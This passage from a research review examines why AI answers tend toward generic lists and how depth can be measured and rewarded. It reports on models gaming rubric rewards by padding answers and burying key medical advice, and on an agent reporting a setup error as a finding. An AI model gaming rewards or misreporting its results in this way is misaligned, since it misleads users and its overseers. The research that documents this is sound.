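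A later test by Tam and colleagues on GPT-4o mini is consistent with this. With a newer OpenAI feature that guarantees the requested fields, the model scored 92% on the maths problems and 86% on the last-letter task, compared with 95% and 83% in ordinary text. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the model reason freely until it produces a particular token, and enforcing the format only after that.

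Many recent models reason through a problem at length before they start the visible answer. A list at the end can't interfere with reasoning that has already taken place, but it can leave out the conclusions. A model might work out how its suggestions are connected and still list them separately, as the managers at 3M may have done with their plans. The reasoning can also address the wrong question. A model could spend a long time checking that its four suggestions are correct without considering which one the company needs.

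The experiments with required formats can't show how often this happens, because their tasks have a single short answer and they use JSON fields rather than bullet points. They support the narrower conclusion that a format does harm when it makes a model answer before it has reasoned.

### Questions that leave out the situation

Even an expert would struggle to give specific advice to someone who asks only "Is coffee good for you?", because the answer may be different for a person with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 questions from five collections used to test models, including Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o classified 76% of the questions as open-ended and 18% as lacking essential information.

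The researchers had models write follow-up questions, each with possible answers, for 1,881 questions that needed more context. For example, they could add "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes" to the coffee question. Each original question had about nine follow-up questions on average, covering the user's background and preferences such as length and level of detail. People who checked a sample considered about three quarters of the follow-up questions important.

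The researchers then compared pairs of models with and without this context. These were the majority choices of human judges between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash:

| Who saw the context | Chose GPT-4o | Chose Gemini | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| Judges and models | 53% | 33% | 14% |

The winner changed only when the models were given the context too, so GPT-4o was apparently better at adapting its answers. The human figures come from at most 100 questions, but the same reversal appeared when models judged all 1,881. Their preference for GPT-4o rose from 39% without context to 68% when both the judges and the answering models had it.

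When judges had context, they also cited surface qualities such as style, tone and length less often, by about 5 to 7 percentage points. For the human judges, some of this drop may be due to the procedure, because with context they first had to check whether each answer met every stated need, which would draw their attention to content.

Without context, GPT-4o gave answers that suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts, in language that lacked technical depth. That fits the idea that a generic answer is a reasonable guess about an unknown reader. But the ratings behind this finding came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the researchers compared such ratings with human ratings only for age, culture and income, not for expertise.

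Missing context limits how specific an answer can be, but it doesn't force a model to write a generic list. Nobody could tell the booking company to move its scheduled reports without knowing or guessing that it had some. The engineer was missing the same information and still gave a better answer by asking whether all requests slowed down and explaining what to do in each case.

Telling the model about the user doesn't always solve the problem. When Malaviya and colleagues gave GPT-4o this context, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that it adapted well to some needs and badly to others. Length and level of detail were among the hardest needs to meet, and they report that its answers were often too simple or too wordy for the person who had asked.

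## How can depth be measured apart from format, and how do current models score?

A program can strip the headings, bullets and bold text from two answers before anyone compares them, or a ranking can adjust for format afterwards, as Arena does with style control. Both make comparisons fairer, but neither measures depth, since the generic advice about the slow web service is just as generic in prose. Removing format can also remove content. A table that ranks risks, like the one Tufte recommended to NASA, loses much of its meaning when it is reduced to a string of words.

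A good measure of depth should score the engineer's advice similarly whether it is written as a paragraph or a numbered list, and should score both versions above the generic advice in either format.

### Criteria written by physicians

Specialists can decide in advance what a good answer to a particular question should contain. OpenAI took this approach to medicine with HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each with a rubric for the next reply. In total, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for these rubrics. One criterion might be that the reply tells the user to call an ambulance, and another that it asks how long the symptoms have lasted.

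The scoring works like the weighted rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, except that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a reply can lose points for bad advice. Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria worth 10, 7 and 3 points, and a negative criterion that deducts 5 points for a harmful recommendation. A reply that meets the two largest criteria but makes the harmful recommendation scores (10 + 7 − 5)/20, or 60%.

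GPT-4.1 checks which criteria a reply meets, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Because it checks one narrow point of content at a time, headings and bold text are less likely to affect the result than when a judge picks the better of two answers.

OpenAI's o3 scored 60% when the benchmark came out, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. On a subset of 1,000 harder conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 reached 46% a few months later. All of these models are now old.

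Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored lower than the models of the time on criteria that other physicians had written. Doctors rarely write chat replies, so they may not have known what one should look like. But about 39% of the criteria concern completeness, and a doctor who gives one clear instruction can't meet many of those.

### Criteria taken from survey articles

HealthBench covers only one field and relies on physicians, whose time is expensive. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) draws its expert criteria more cheaply from survey articles, in which researchers review the literature on a topic. GPT-4.1 mini turned sections of these articles into about 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with up to eight rubric items per question.

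An answer satisfies an information item by giving a particular finding or comparison, a depth item by explaining or elaborating, and a citation item by citing a certain paper. Each draft rubric had four information items, two depth items and two citation items, so depth items made up a quarter of it. The final rubrics combine the most important items from two drafts, one based on the survey article and one on the model's own knowledge.

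Thirty-one annotators, nearly all PhD students, checked samples in their own fields. They thought that 87% of the items deserved at least a sentence in an answer, but that leaving out a given item would make the answer worse only about 70% of the time, so a fair number of items were optional.

The rubrics only slightly improved model judges' agreement with experts. Two experts agreed on which answer was better 84% of the time. GPT-based judges agreed with the experts 71% of the time without a rubric. Combining the judges' verdicts with rubric scores raised this to 74%, closing about a quarter of the gap with the experts' own agreement rate.

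Of the 18 systems that Yifei and colleagues tested, Perplexity's deep research agent did best, with 75% coverage. Systems without an agent that plans its own searches all scored 70% or lower. But these averages include partial credit, and the best system fully met only 49% of the items that asked for comparisons and 48% of those that asked for limitations. These items matter for depth because they are the most like the engineer's remarks about which remedy to try first and when the advice doesn't apply. The best system also fully met fewer than 11% of the citation items. The systems date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

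A rubric item can also be too easy. One of the paper's example questions is how the frequency of terms in training data influences numerical reasoning, and one of its rubric items is whether the answer discusses the correlation between the two. Almost any answer that stayed on the subject would meet it.

### Why a rubric can reward breadth

A rubric is itself a list, so counting the items an answer meets can favour the answer that mentions the most things. Here is a small rubric for the slow web service, with two ways of awarding points:

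| Criterion | Equal points | Unequal points | Generic list | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests caching | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Suggests faster queries | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Mentions another server | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains what to try first, and why | 1 | 5 | No | Yes |

If every criterion carries equal points, the generic list scores 3 out of 4 and the engineer's answer scores 2 out of 4. With unequal points, the generic list scores 3 out of 8 and the engineer's answer scores 6 out of 8. Neither version of the rubric counts format, yet they rank the answers in opposite orders. The ranking depends on whether the rubric's writer thought to include a criterion for giving a reason, and on how many points it carried.

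Better weights solve only part of the problem. An answer that listed all four suggestions and gave the engineer's reasoning in its tenth paragraph would get full marks under either system. Most rubric items check whether something is present, but selection partly means leaving things out. Negative points can help, as in HealthBench, although a rubric writer would struggle to list every true but useless remark in advance.

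### Separate scores for breadth and depth

Counting facts also doesn't capture how they relate. A report that says a little about every topic gets the same score as one that covers a few topics thoroughly if each includes 30 of 100 facts. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by arranging the facts in a tree.

The test cases come from 48 trees of linked subjects. Each tree starts at a topic's Wikipedia article and follows links up to three steps away. A tree about flood control might lead to the Delta Works in the Netherlands, then to the Maeslant storm barrier, which is part of them, and then to Rotterdam, which the barrier protects. Each test case uses ten of a tree's main branches. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a research question to fit those branches and turned each link into a rubric item, which a report meets by covering the relationship between the two linked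 subjects. The agents being tested see only the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks their reports against the items, and partial coverage counts as none.

Breadth is the average coverage of the ten branches, weighted equally. A report scores higher on depth if it follows a chain without gaps. For example, a report that explains how the barrier protects Rotterdam but doesn't connect the barrier to the Delta Works gets less credit for Rotterdam. The depth score also gives more weight to the branches a report covers best, since a report can be deep without covering every branch in equal depth.

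The overall score for each case is the geometric mean of breadth $B$ and depth $D$:

$$S = \sqrt{B \times D}$$

This penalises an uneven report, as a comparison with the plain average shows:

| Report | Breadth | Depth | Plain average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad but shallow | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The formula treats the two scores alike, so a report with a breadth of 0.20 and a depth of 0.90 would also get 0.42. A specialist's report that follows only one line of reasoning can therefore score as low as a broad, shallow list.

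Huang and colleagues tested 16 agents on 144 cases. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Agent | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.1 | 61.9 | 57.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 49.1 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| o3 Deep Research | 45.8 | 54.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, researchers' search tools | 46.6 | 50.4 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.1 | 54.0 | 47.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 40.0 | 54.1 | 46.1 |
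| GLM 5.2 | 44.6 | 47.1 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, its own web search | 31.1 | 44.1 | 36.5 |

All 16 agents score higher for depth than for breadth, but the depth score favours each report's best branches, so the two scores can't be compared directly. Comparing the agents' ranks on each score is more useful. Perplexity's agent comes 11th for breadth and 3rd for depth, while GLM 5.2 comes 5th for breadth and 10th for depth. Their overall scores are less than a point apart, so a single score would have hidden this difference.

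In practice, the penalty for uneven reports has little effect on overall scores. Perplexity's agent has the largest gap between the two scores, at 14 points, yet its overall score is only one point below their plain average. No agent's scores were nearly as far apart as the 0.90 and 0.20 in the invented example.

The two rows for Qwen3.8 Max are for the same model with different search tools and a different research procedure. Their scores differ by 11 points, which is more than the gap between first place and fourth. So the scores apply to whole systems, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model itself can't write a deep report.

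The judge's verdicts agreed closely with human ones (0.893, where 1 is perfect). This agreement is evidence that the judge can tell whether a report covers a given relationship, but not that a good report should cover it. Each case has about 306 items, most of them about links three steps from the topic, and an expert might sensibly ignore hundreds of them.

DRBench Pro also takes all its facts from Wikipedia, whereas DepthCharge, the test of increasingly specialised questions, used Wikipedia only for its common and textbook tiers. Depth here therefore means following connections between encyclopedia articles. This is closer to the relational level of the SOLO scale than a plain count of facts would be, because each item tests a relationship. But the engineer's reply would still score badly because it discusses only one cause.

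### Marks for insight

A model judge can also score depth directly, without a list of required facts. In *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*, Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025) scored answers for clarity, factuality and insightfulness. They define insightfulness as analytical nuance and depth of reasoning. Their system generated 20 answers to each of 1,000 questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored them. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and used DPO to train a Qwen model on the pairs.

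| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 6.71 | 8.18 |
| Insightfulness | 6.52 | 7.50 |
| Factuality | 43.4 | 44.3 |
| Searches per question | 1.03 | 1.20 |

Insightfulness rose by almost a point on new questions, while factuality barely changed and the model searched only slightly more. Perhaps it learned to reason better about much the same material. But the same procedure selected the training pairs and graded the result, so the model may also have learned to write in a way that o3-mini rates as insightful.

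In the training pairs, the chosen answers led the rejected ones by 2.3 points on insightfulness but by 3.2 points on clarity, so the pairs gave a stronger signal for clarity than for depth. If clarity influences the judge's insightfulness scores, clearer writing alone could account for some of the gain.

*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed depth score for literature surveys, covering critical analysis, novelty, specificity and ideas for future research. Agreement between its judge and human experts was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the 0.70 between experts. The paper's own system scored 7.9 out of 10 for depth, and the best of four older systems scored 7.5.

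SurveyX and LiRA, two of the older systems, both scored 5.8 for depth, but SurveyX scored 9.3 for relevance and LiRA only 1.4. LiRA has no search component, so the researchers added one from another system, which may not have suited it. The difference is mildly reassuring because it shows that the judge didn't give every quality the same score. But it also shows that a survey can get a respectable depth score while being almost entirely off the subject, so depth scores need to be reported alongside relevance scores.

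Yang and colleagues also ran a test in which good presentation helps very little. They asked an AI coding agent to improve a method for solving physics equations with neural networks. In separate runs, the agent had either no survey or one survey as its only source of literature, written by people, an older AI system or DeepSurvey. It did best with the DeepSurvey survey, which explained what failure each technique corrects and when the technique applies. With that survey, the agent achieved a relative error of 0.015, compared with 0.038 for the best published result.

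This comes closer to showing whether following the advice solves the problem, which is what the booking company would want to know. However, it is one task, and the researchers report only the best of three runs for each condition, so luck could explain part of the difference.

### Choosing between research proposals

Someone with expert judgement should also be able to recognise the better of two ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

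The best model chose correctly in about 55 of 92 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and this was the best of several models, so the result is weak evidence that any of them could do the task. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so the rerun doesn't show that models have become worse at choosing, but it gives no sign of improvement either.

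These results are much less encouraging than those for DRBench Pro, where the judge agreed closely with people. Differences between the tasks probably explain the gap. Choosing the more promising of two competent proposals requires knowledge of which problems matter and what would probably go wrong, whereas checking whether a report mentions that a barrier protects Rotterdam only requires finding a passage. Automatic measures seem most reliable for coverage, which is the part of a good answer that a generic list already provides.

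### When many models give the same answer

If an answer is generic, other models will probably give it too. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this sameness in *Artificial Hivemind*, using open-ended requests from a collection of about 26,000. In one example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver.

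To measure similarity, a model converted each answer into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar numbers. This method needs no expert or rubric, and it can detect familiar content even when every answer is well written. But it isn't entirely independent of format, because shared headings may make two answers look more alike than their content justifies.

Similarity between answers is good evidence of generic content only when a question has many good answers. Twenty-five engineers who all measured a database at 90% use might agree on the diagnosis, and their agreement would be a reason to trust it. A model's answer could also be unusual because it is wrong. These objections matter less for requests such as the metaphor, where nothing forces the models to agree.

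For advice, it would be more informative to give the same model several different cases. Suppose a researcher described five companies whose web services were slow for five different reasons. If the model gave them all nearly the same four suggestions, its advice would be generic. Comparing different models' answers to the same question can't show this.

### Grading by people who do the work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

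Epoch graded the results against rubrics that describe what it expects from an employee. A task passed only if the work met the whole standard, so that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected such work from an employee or sent it back for revision. They add that the models may have met mostly the easier criteria.

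Epoch tested six models again in November, including two that had just come out. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre.

A model can have a high average score and still pass very few tasks. If a task had ten requirements, and a model had an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time. This is one reason 82% shouldn't be read as the share of Epoch's work that Fable 5.2 can do.

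The difference between the two models is more surprising, because they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Most benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and models did best on the parts of Epoch's work most like this, such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. A model's scores on ordinary benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on work that someone has to judge.

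The models can handle some presentation tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch's tests benefit from graders who do the same work themselves and know what the results are for. But the tests cover one organisation and a handful of tasks, and its staff may judge work in their own specialities more strictly than an outside customer would. The tests also don't separate depth from format, because an employee's work has to be good in both respects.

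The individual failures are more informative about depth than the averages, and several closely resemble the faults of a generic list. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. The October models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments, much as the generic list names caching without explaining what to cache or how to tell whether it worked.

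Fable 5.1 had a similar problem with a more demanding graphic. Epoch had provided many examples of its style, but the model produced a cluttered chart with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. The content of such a chart needn't be generic, since it can all come from the data at hand. The fault is in choosing what to include, and lists can have the same fault.

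Other failures had little to do with generic content. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about what those models could do. The conclusion was wrong, and a researcher would have suspected the setup first. But because it was specific and new, it might have earned credit under a rubric that rewarded specific findings.

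The November models also tended to rely on their first attempts. This lack of persistence could spoil original work as easily as generic work. And they preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference may leave its own shallow drafts unrevised and, as a judge, may give them high marks for insight.

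## Which remedies add depth, and which only change the format?

A remedy adds depth only if it improves the content, for example if the answer now identifies a likely cause or explains why one step should come before another. Telling a chatbot to stop using bullet points may just turn the generic advice about the slow web service into a paragraph, and the company still won't know what to do first. Researchers and developers have tried changing the reward, the training text and the instructions. Few of them measured depth directly, so it is easy to mistake a change of format for an improvement.

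### Taking format out of the reward

The simplest way to stop a reward model from favouring lists is to delete every preference pair that contains one. When Zhang and colleagues did this for lists and bold text, they lost 57% of their pairs, and the reward model they trained on the rest was worse at judging other qualities.

Their better method gives each answer two scores, one for quality ($r_A$) and one for format ($r_D$). Training fits the sum of the two scores to the raters' choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula as usual. It also tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

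$$|\rho(r_A, n)| - \rho(r_D, n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of list items or bold words in an answer, and ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The first term keeps the quality score unrelated to the amount of formatting, and the second ties the format score to it. In the flood example, where raters chose the list 60 times in 100 for its layout alone, the bonus of 0.4 should end up in the format score. The developer then throws that score away and trains the language model on quality alone. (The paper says at one point that it keeps the format score instead, which must be a slip.)

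Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced this design in 2024, under the name ODIN, to separate quality from length. Formatting is harder to separate because every answer has a length, but fewer than 2% of the answers contained bold text. Many batches therefore had no bold text from which to calculate a correlation, and the first version of the method made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by sorting the pairs by whether they contained the format and skipping the extra term for batches without it.

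The table shows how often each reward model chose the formatted version of the same content. The last four columns give each model's accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models.

| Reward model | Chose the bold text | Chose the list | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
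| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The reward model with two scores is almost neutral on both formats and about as accurate as the uncorrected one. However, Zhang and colleagues only used it to re-rank existing language models, which moved the Llama models down and Claude and GPT-4 up. Training a language model with it might not have reduced the number of lists much, since lists had become more common even in training with their other list-neutral reward model.

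Even a perfect correction would only remove the generic list's bonus for format, without rewarding the depth of the engineer's diagnosis. The correction can also take away credit for substance that happens to come in lists, as style control can on Arena.

### Teaching a reward model to dislike vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues aimed at content more directly by retraining reward models on artificial pairs of answers. To build a pair for vagueness, they took an existing pair in which neither answer was vague, kept the chosen answer unchanged, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one to be vague.

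Suppose raters had preferred the engineer's diagnosis to a specific but mistaken answer that blamed the company's internet provider. GPT-4o would rewrite the mistaken answer as broad remarks about performance, and the engineer's diagnosis would still be labelled the better answer. From many such pairs, the reward model learns to treat vagueness as a sign of a bad answer. The researchers did the same for their other four features and mixed in pairs from Chatbot Arena so that the new data wouldn't differ too much from ordinary conversations.

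Average miscalibration, which is how often a reward model disagrees with most raters, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, compared with 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. People had liked the lists, and the reward models had favoured them to about the same degree, but training on the new pairs led the models to associate lists with rejected answers. This kind of retraining should therefore target only features that people dislike. It can also have unintended effects. After Park and colleagues retrained a reward model called FsfairX to correct several other biases, it chose lists 84% of the time in Zhang's tests, up from 68.5%.

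Retraining against vagueness is a more promising way to add depth than removing format, because it could improve the engineer's advice both as a paragraph and as numbered steps. But specific advice can still be wrong, and Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models, not the answers of a language model trained with them. GPT-4o wrote the vague answers in both the training and test pairs, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's kind of vagueness.

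### Rewarding particular content

Rubrics can reward depth more directly, since a criterion can ask for a particular cause or reason. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that they had kept out of the training:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
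| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics worked about as well as human ones when the model could base them on a good answer, and clearly less well when it couldn't. This suggests that the expertise behind the criteria matters more than who writes them. In the main experiments, a fixed set of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question. The generic advice about the web service would meet both of those criteria.

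HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so a model trained on rubrics has an advantage there. But training on rubrics also beat training on a judge's plain score by up to a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that gives no extra credit for length or formatting.

Experts can't write a rubric for every training question, so Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained a model to do it. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts judging each pair. The rubric writer earned its main reward when its rubric gave a higher score to the report that most experts had preferred. The researchers then used different kinds of rubric to train the same research agent:

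| Rubrics used in training | Chose the experts' preferred report | Agent's depth score | Agent's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.5 | 41.8 |
| General, written by people | 48.8% | 39.8 | 42.9 |
| Specific, written by GPT-5 | 60.8% | 39.7 | 43.4 |
| Specific, by the trained rubric writer | 65.7% | 48.1 | 49.3 |

The general rubrics predicted the experts' choices no better than chance, and training on them barely helped. The trained rubric writer raised the depth score by almost ten points. GPT-5's rubrics did surprisingly little, given that they were only five points worse than the trained writer's at predicting the experts' choices.

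A model judge gave the depth scores. Its scores also rose by 9.4 points for comprehensiveness and 6.3 for readability, so the reports may have improved in every way, or a better general impression may have raised all the scores. Lv and colleagues list reasoning depth among the qualities that remain hard to assess.

### Naming things without explaining them

A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without adding substance. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics. Three leading models then compared its answers from before and after training. These judges chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but relevance fell by 1.10, factual correctness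 by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something in the answer. Only 8.6% was for making true claims or leaving out unwanted material. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly.

The judges that supplied the rewards also gave credit too easily. Mahmoud and colleagues collected about 53,000 cases in which a training judge accepted a point that all three leading models rejected. In about a fifth of these cases, the answer was merely on the right topic. In another sixth, it contained the main claim but not the reason or qualification that the criterion required. A judge like that could give the generic list credit for explanations it doesn't contain.

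*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how this kind of padding affects the rubric reward by editing a model's answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore omit its most important advice, mention one more possible illness and still score higher.

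Training had the effect one would expect from these incentives. The score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, rose from 26.6% to 32.1% on HealthBench's ordinary criteria. It fell from 54.1% to 26.0% on a separate set of criteria, written by physicians, about whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. The answers became about four times as long. The trained model wrote about 10,900 characters in reply to "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

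Shortening the answers didn't solve the problem. A version whose answers were 42% shorter scored 27.1% on the main decision. Raising the β penalty restored the score, but only because it kept the model from learning much. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset raised the score to 66.3%, so the data weren't the cause.

These results come from small models, and model judges did the scoring. The effect also varied by subject. A similar measure fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general conversation, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

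### Scoring related criteria together

The researchers blame the way rubric scores are usually added up, which lets easy points make up for a missing important one. They propose grouping related criteria and giving credit only when an answer meets every criterion in the group.

Suppose a rubric for the slow web service gives one point each for naming a likely cause, explaining how it slows the service, and telling the company how to check. An answer that only names the database earns one point if the judge scores the criteria separately, but none if they are grouped so that an answer must meet all three to earn the three points.

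The value of meeting one criterion then depends on the rest of the group. If the model meets each of the other two 20% of the time, independently, naming a cause is worth 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 points on average. If it meets them 90% of the time, naming a cause is worth 2.43 points. The model therefore gains most by completing an explanation that is nearly finished. The table shows the results in medicine:

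| Reward | Ordinary criteria | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6% | 54.1% |
| Criteria scored separately | 32.1% | 26.0% |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0% | 36.8% |

In the last row, a failure condition cancels a group's points, for example if the advice would delay urgent care. Grouping alone recovered about a third of the loss, and a single overall mark did about as well as the most elaborate method. That agrees with Gunjal's finding that one overall mark worked best. None of these methods fully restored the main-decision score, partly because a model can still gain points by adding material that satisfies another group. In science, grouping the original criteria or rewriting them one by one helped little, but doing both made a clear difference.

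*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that an independent measure of quality rose, peaked and then fell during training while the rubric score kept improving. It proposes leaving out some criteria at random so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some parts of a rubric score fall as the total rises. They suggest comparing answers on each quality separately, and using overall preferences to find qualities that the rubric leaves out. Using preferences this way could help when the rubric's author forgot to ask for reasons, if the preferences favour answers that give reasons.

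### What developers tell their models about lists

Developers can also give a trained model instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's message. An older prompt on Anthropic's *System prompts* page told Claude not to use bullet points in reports or explanations unless the user asked for a list. It told Claude to write lists as sentences instead, such as "some things include: x, y, and z". Claude could follow this rule by writing "Some things to try include caching, faster queries, more servers and monitoring", which is as generic as the same advice in bullet points.

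A later rule, for Claude Fable 5.0, was more flexible. It called for the minimum formatting needed for clarity, and allowed a list when the user asked for one or when the content was so multifaceted that a list was essential. Each bullet had to be at least a sentence or two long. That leaves room for a reason, but a generic bullet such as "Add caching. Caching can improve performance" would also meet the requirement.

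Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares this rule with its successor and concludes that prompts have to change to suit each model's quirks. If so, training alone hasn't removed the habit. Willison points out that other instructions follow the prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), depending on which tools and features are switched on, and that Anthropic hasn't published all of them.

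*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it described the default formatting guidance as a matter of clarity and usability, and gave "neat bullet points" as one acceptable style. It put accuracy and competence under a different heading. That division is sensible because layout rules can make an answer easier to read but can't supply a diagnosis.

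### Asking for one style and losing another

Users and developers often ask for a quality such as brevity or expertise instead of a layout. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how asking for one quality affects others. They asked Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini to reply in one of 12 styles and compared each reply with one written without a style instruction. Qwen3-8B judged which reply showed more of each quality. It rated the concise replies more expert than the ordinary ones only 25.6% of the time, and more helpful 23.2% of the time.

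The researchers then asked Llama 3 to be both concise and expert:

| Instruction | More concise than the ordinary reply | More expert than the ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 81% | 28% |
| Expert | 48% | 71% |
| Concise and expert | 48% | 71% |

Asking for both conciseness and expertise had almost exactly the same effect as asking for expertise alone. Pushing the model's internal activity towards expertise didn't work any better, giving 37% for conciseness and 66% for expertise.

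These figures describe how expert a reply seemed to a small model, which may have taken length as a sign of expertise. Cho and colleagues studied only the first reply in a conversation and didn't test the largest models. GPT-5-mini showed much weaker side effects than Qwen3-8B on practical requests, so newer models may handle such instructions better.

### Getting more varied answers

A model that nearly always gives missing caches as the cause would be more useful if it sometimes suggested scheduled reports. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) studied how training narrows what models write about by having Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". They compared features such as the setting, genre and main character's name. Fine-tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base models, and the gap was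 wider for larger models. Asking for several different stories in one conversation increased the variety but didn't close the gap.

Their own method starts in pretraining, where they put short tags for topic, people, place and so on in front of each passage, and the model learns to write both the tags and the text. Fine-tuning trains the model to write an answer that fits the tags but doesn't train its choice of tags, so that choice should stay as varied as it was in pretraining. When the finished model gets a question, it writes tags first and then an answer to match.

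For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. The model's average score on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning had a much smaller effect, so developers can't easily apply the method to a model they already have. The experiments also didn't include preference training.

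Varied answers aren't necessarily deeper. In one story in the paper, the crime rate soars, followed by "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field", which is unusual but not good. For the booking company, more variety would make scheduled reports more likely to come up, but someone would still have to find out whether they were the cause. Springer and colleagues suggest that tags could one day describe the strategy of a mathematical proof. A tag that named a suspected cause might do something similar for advice, but nobody has tested this.

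### What a user can do

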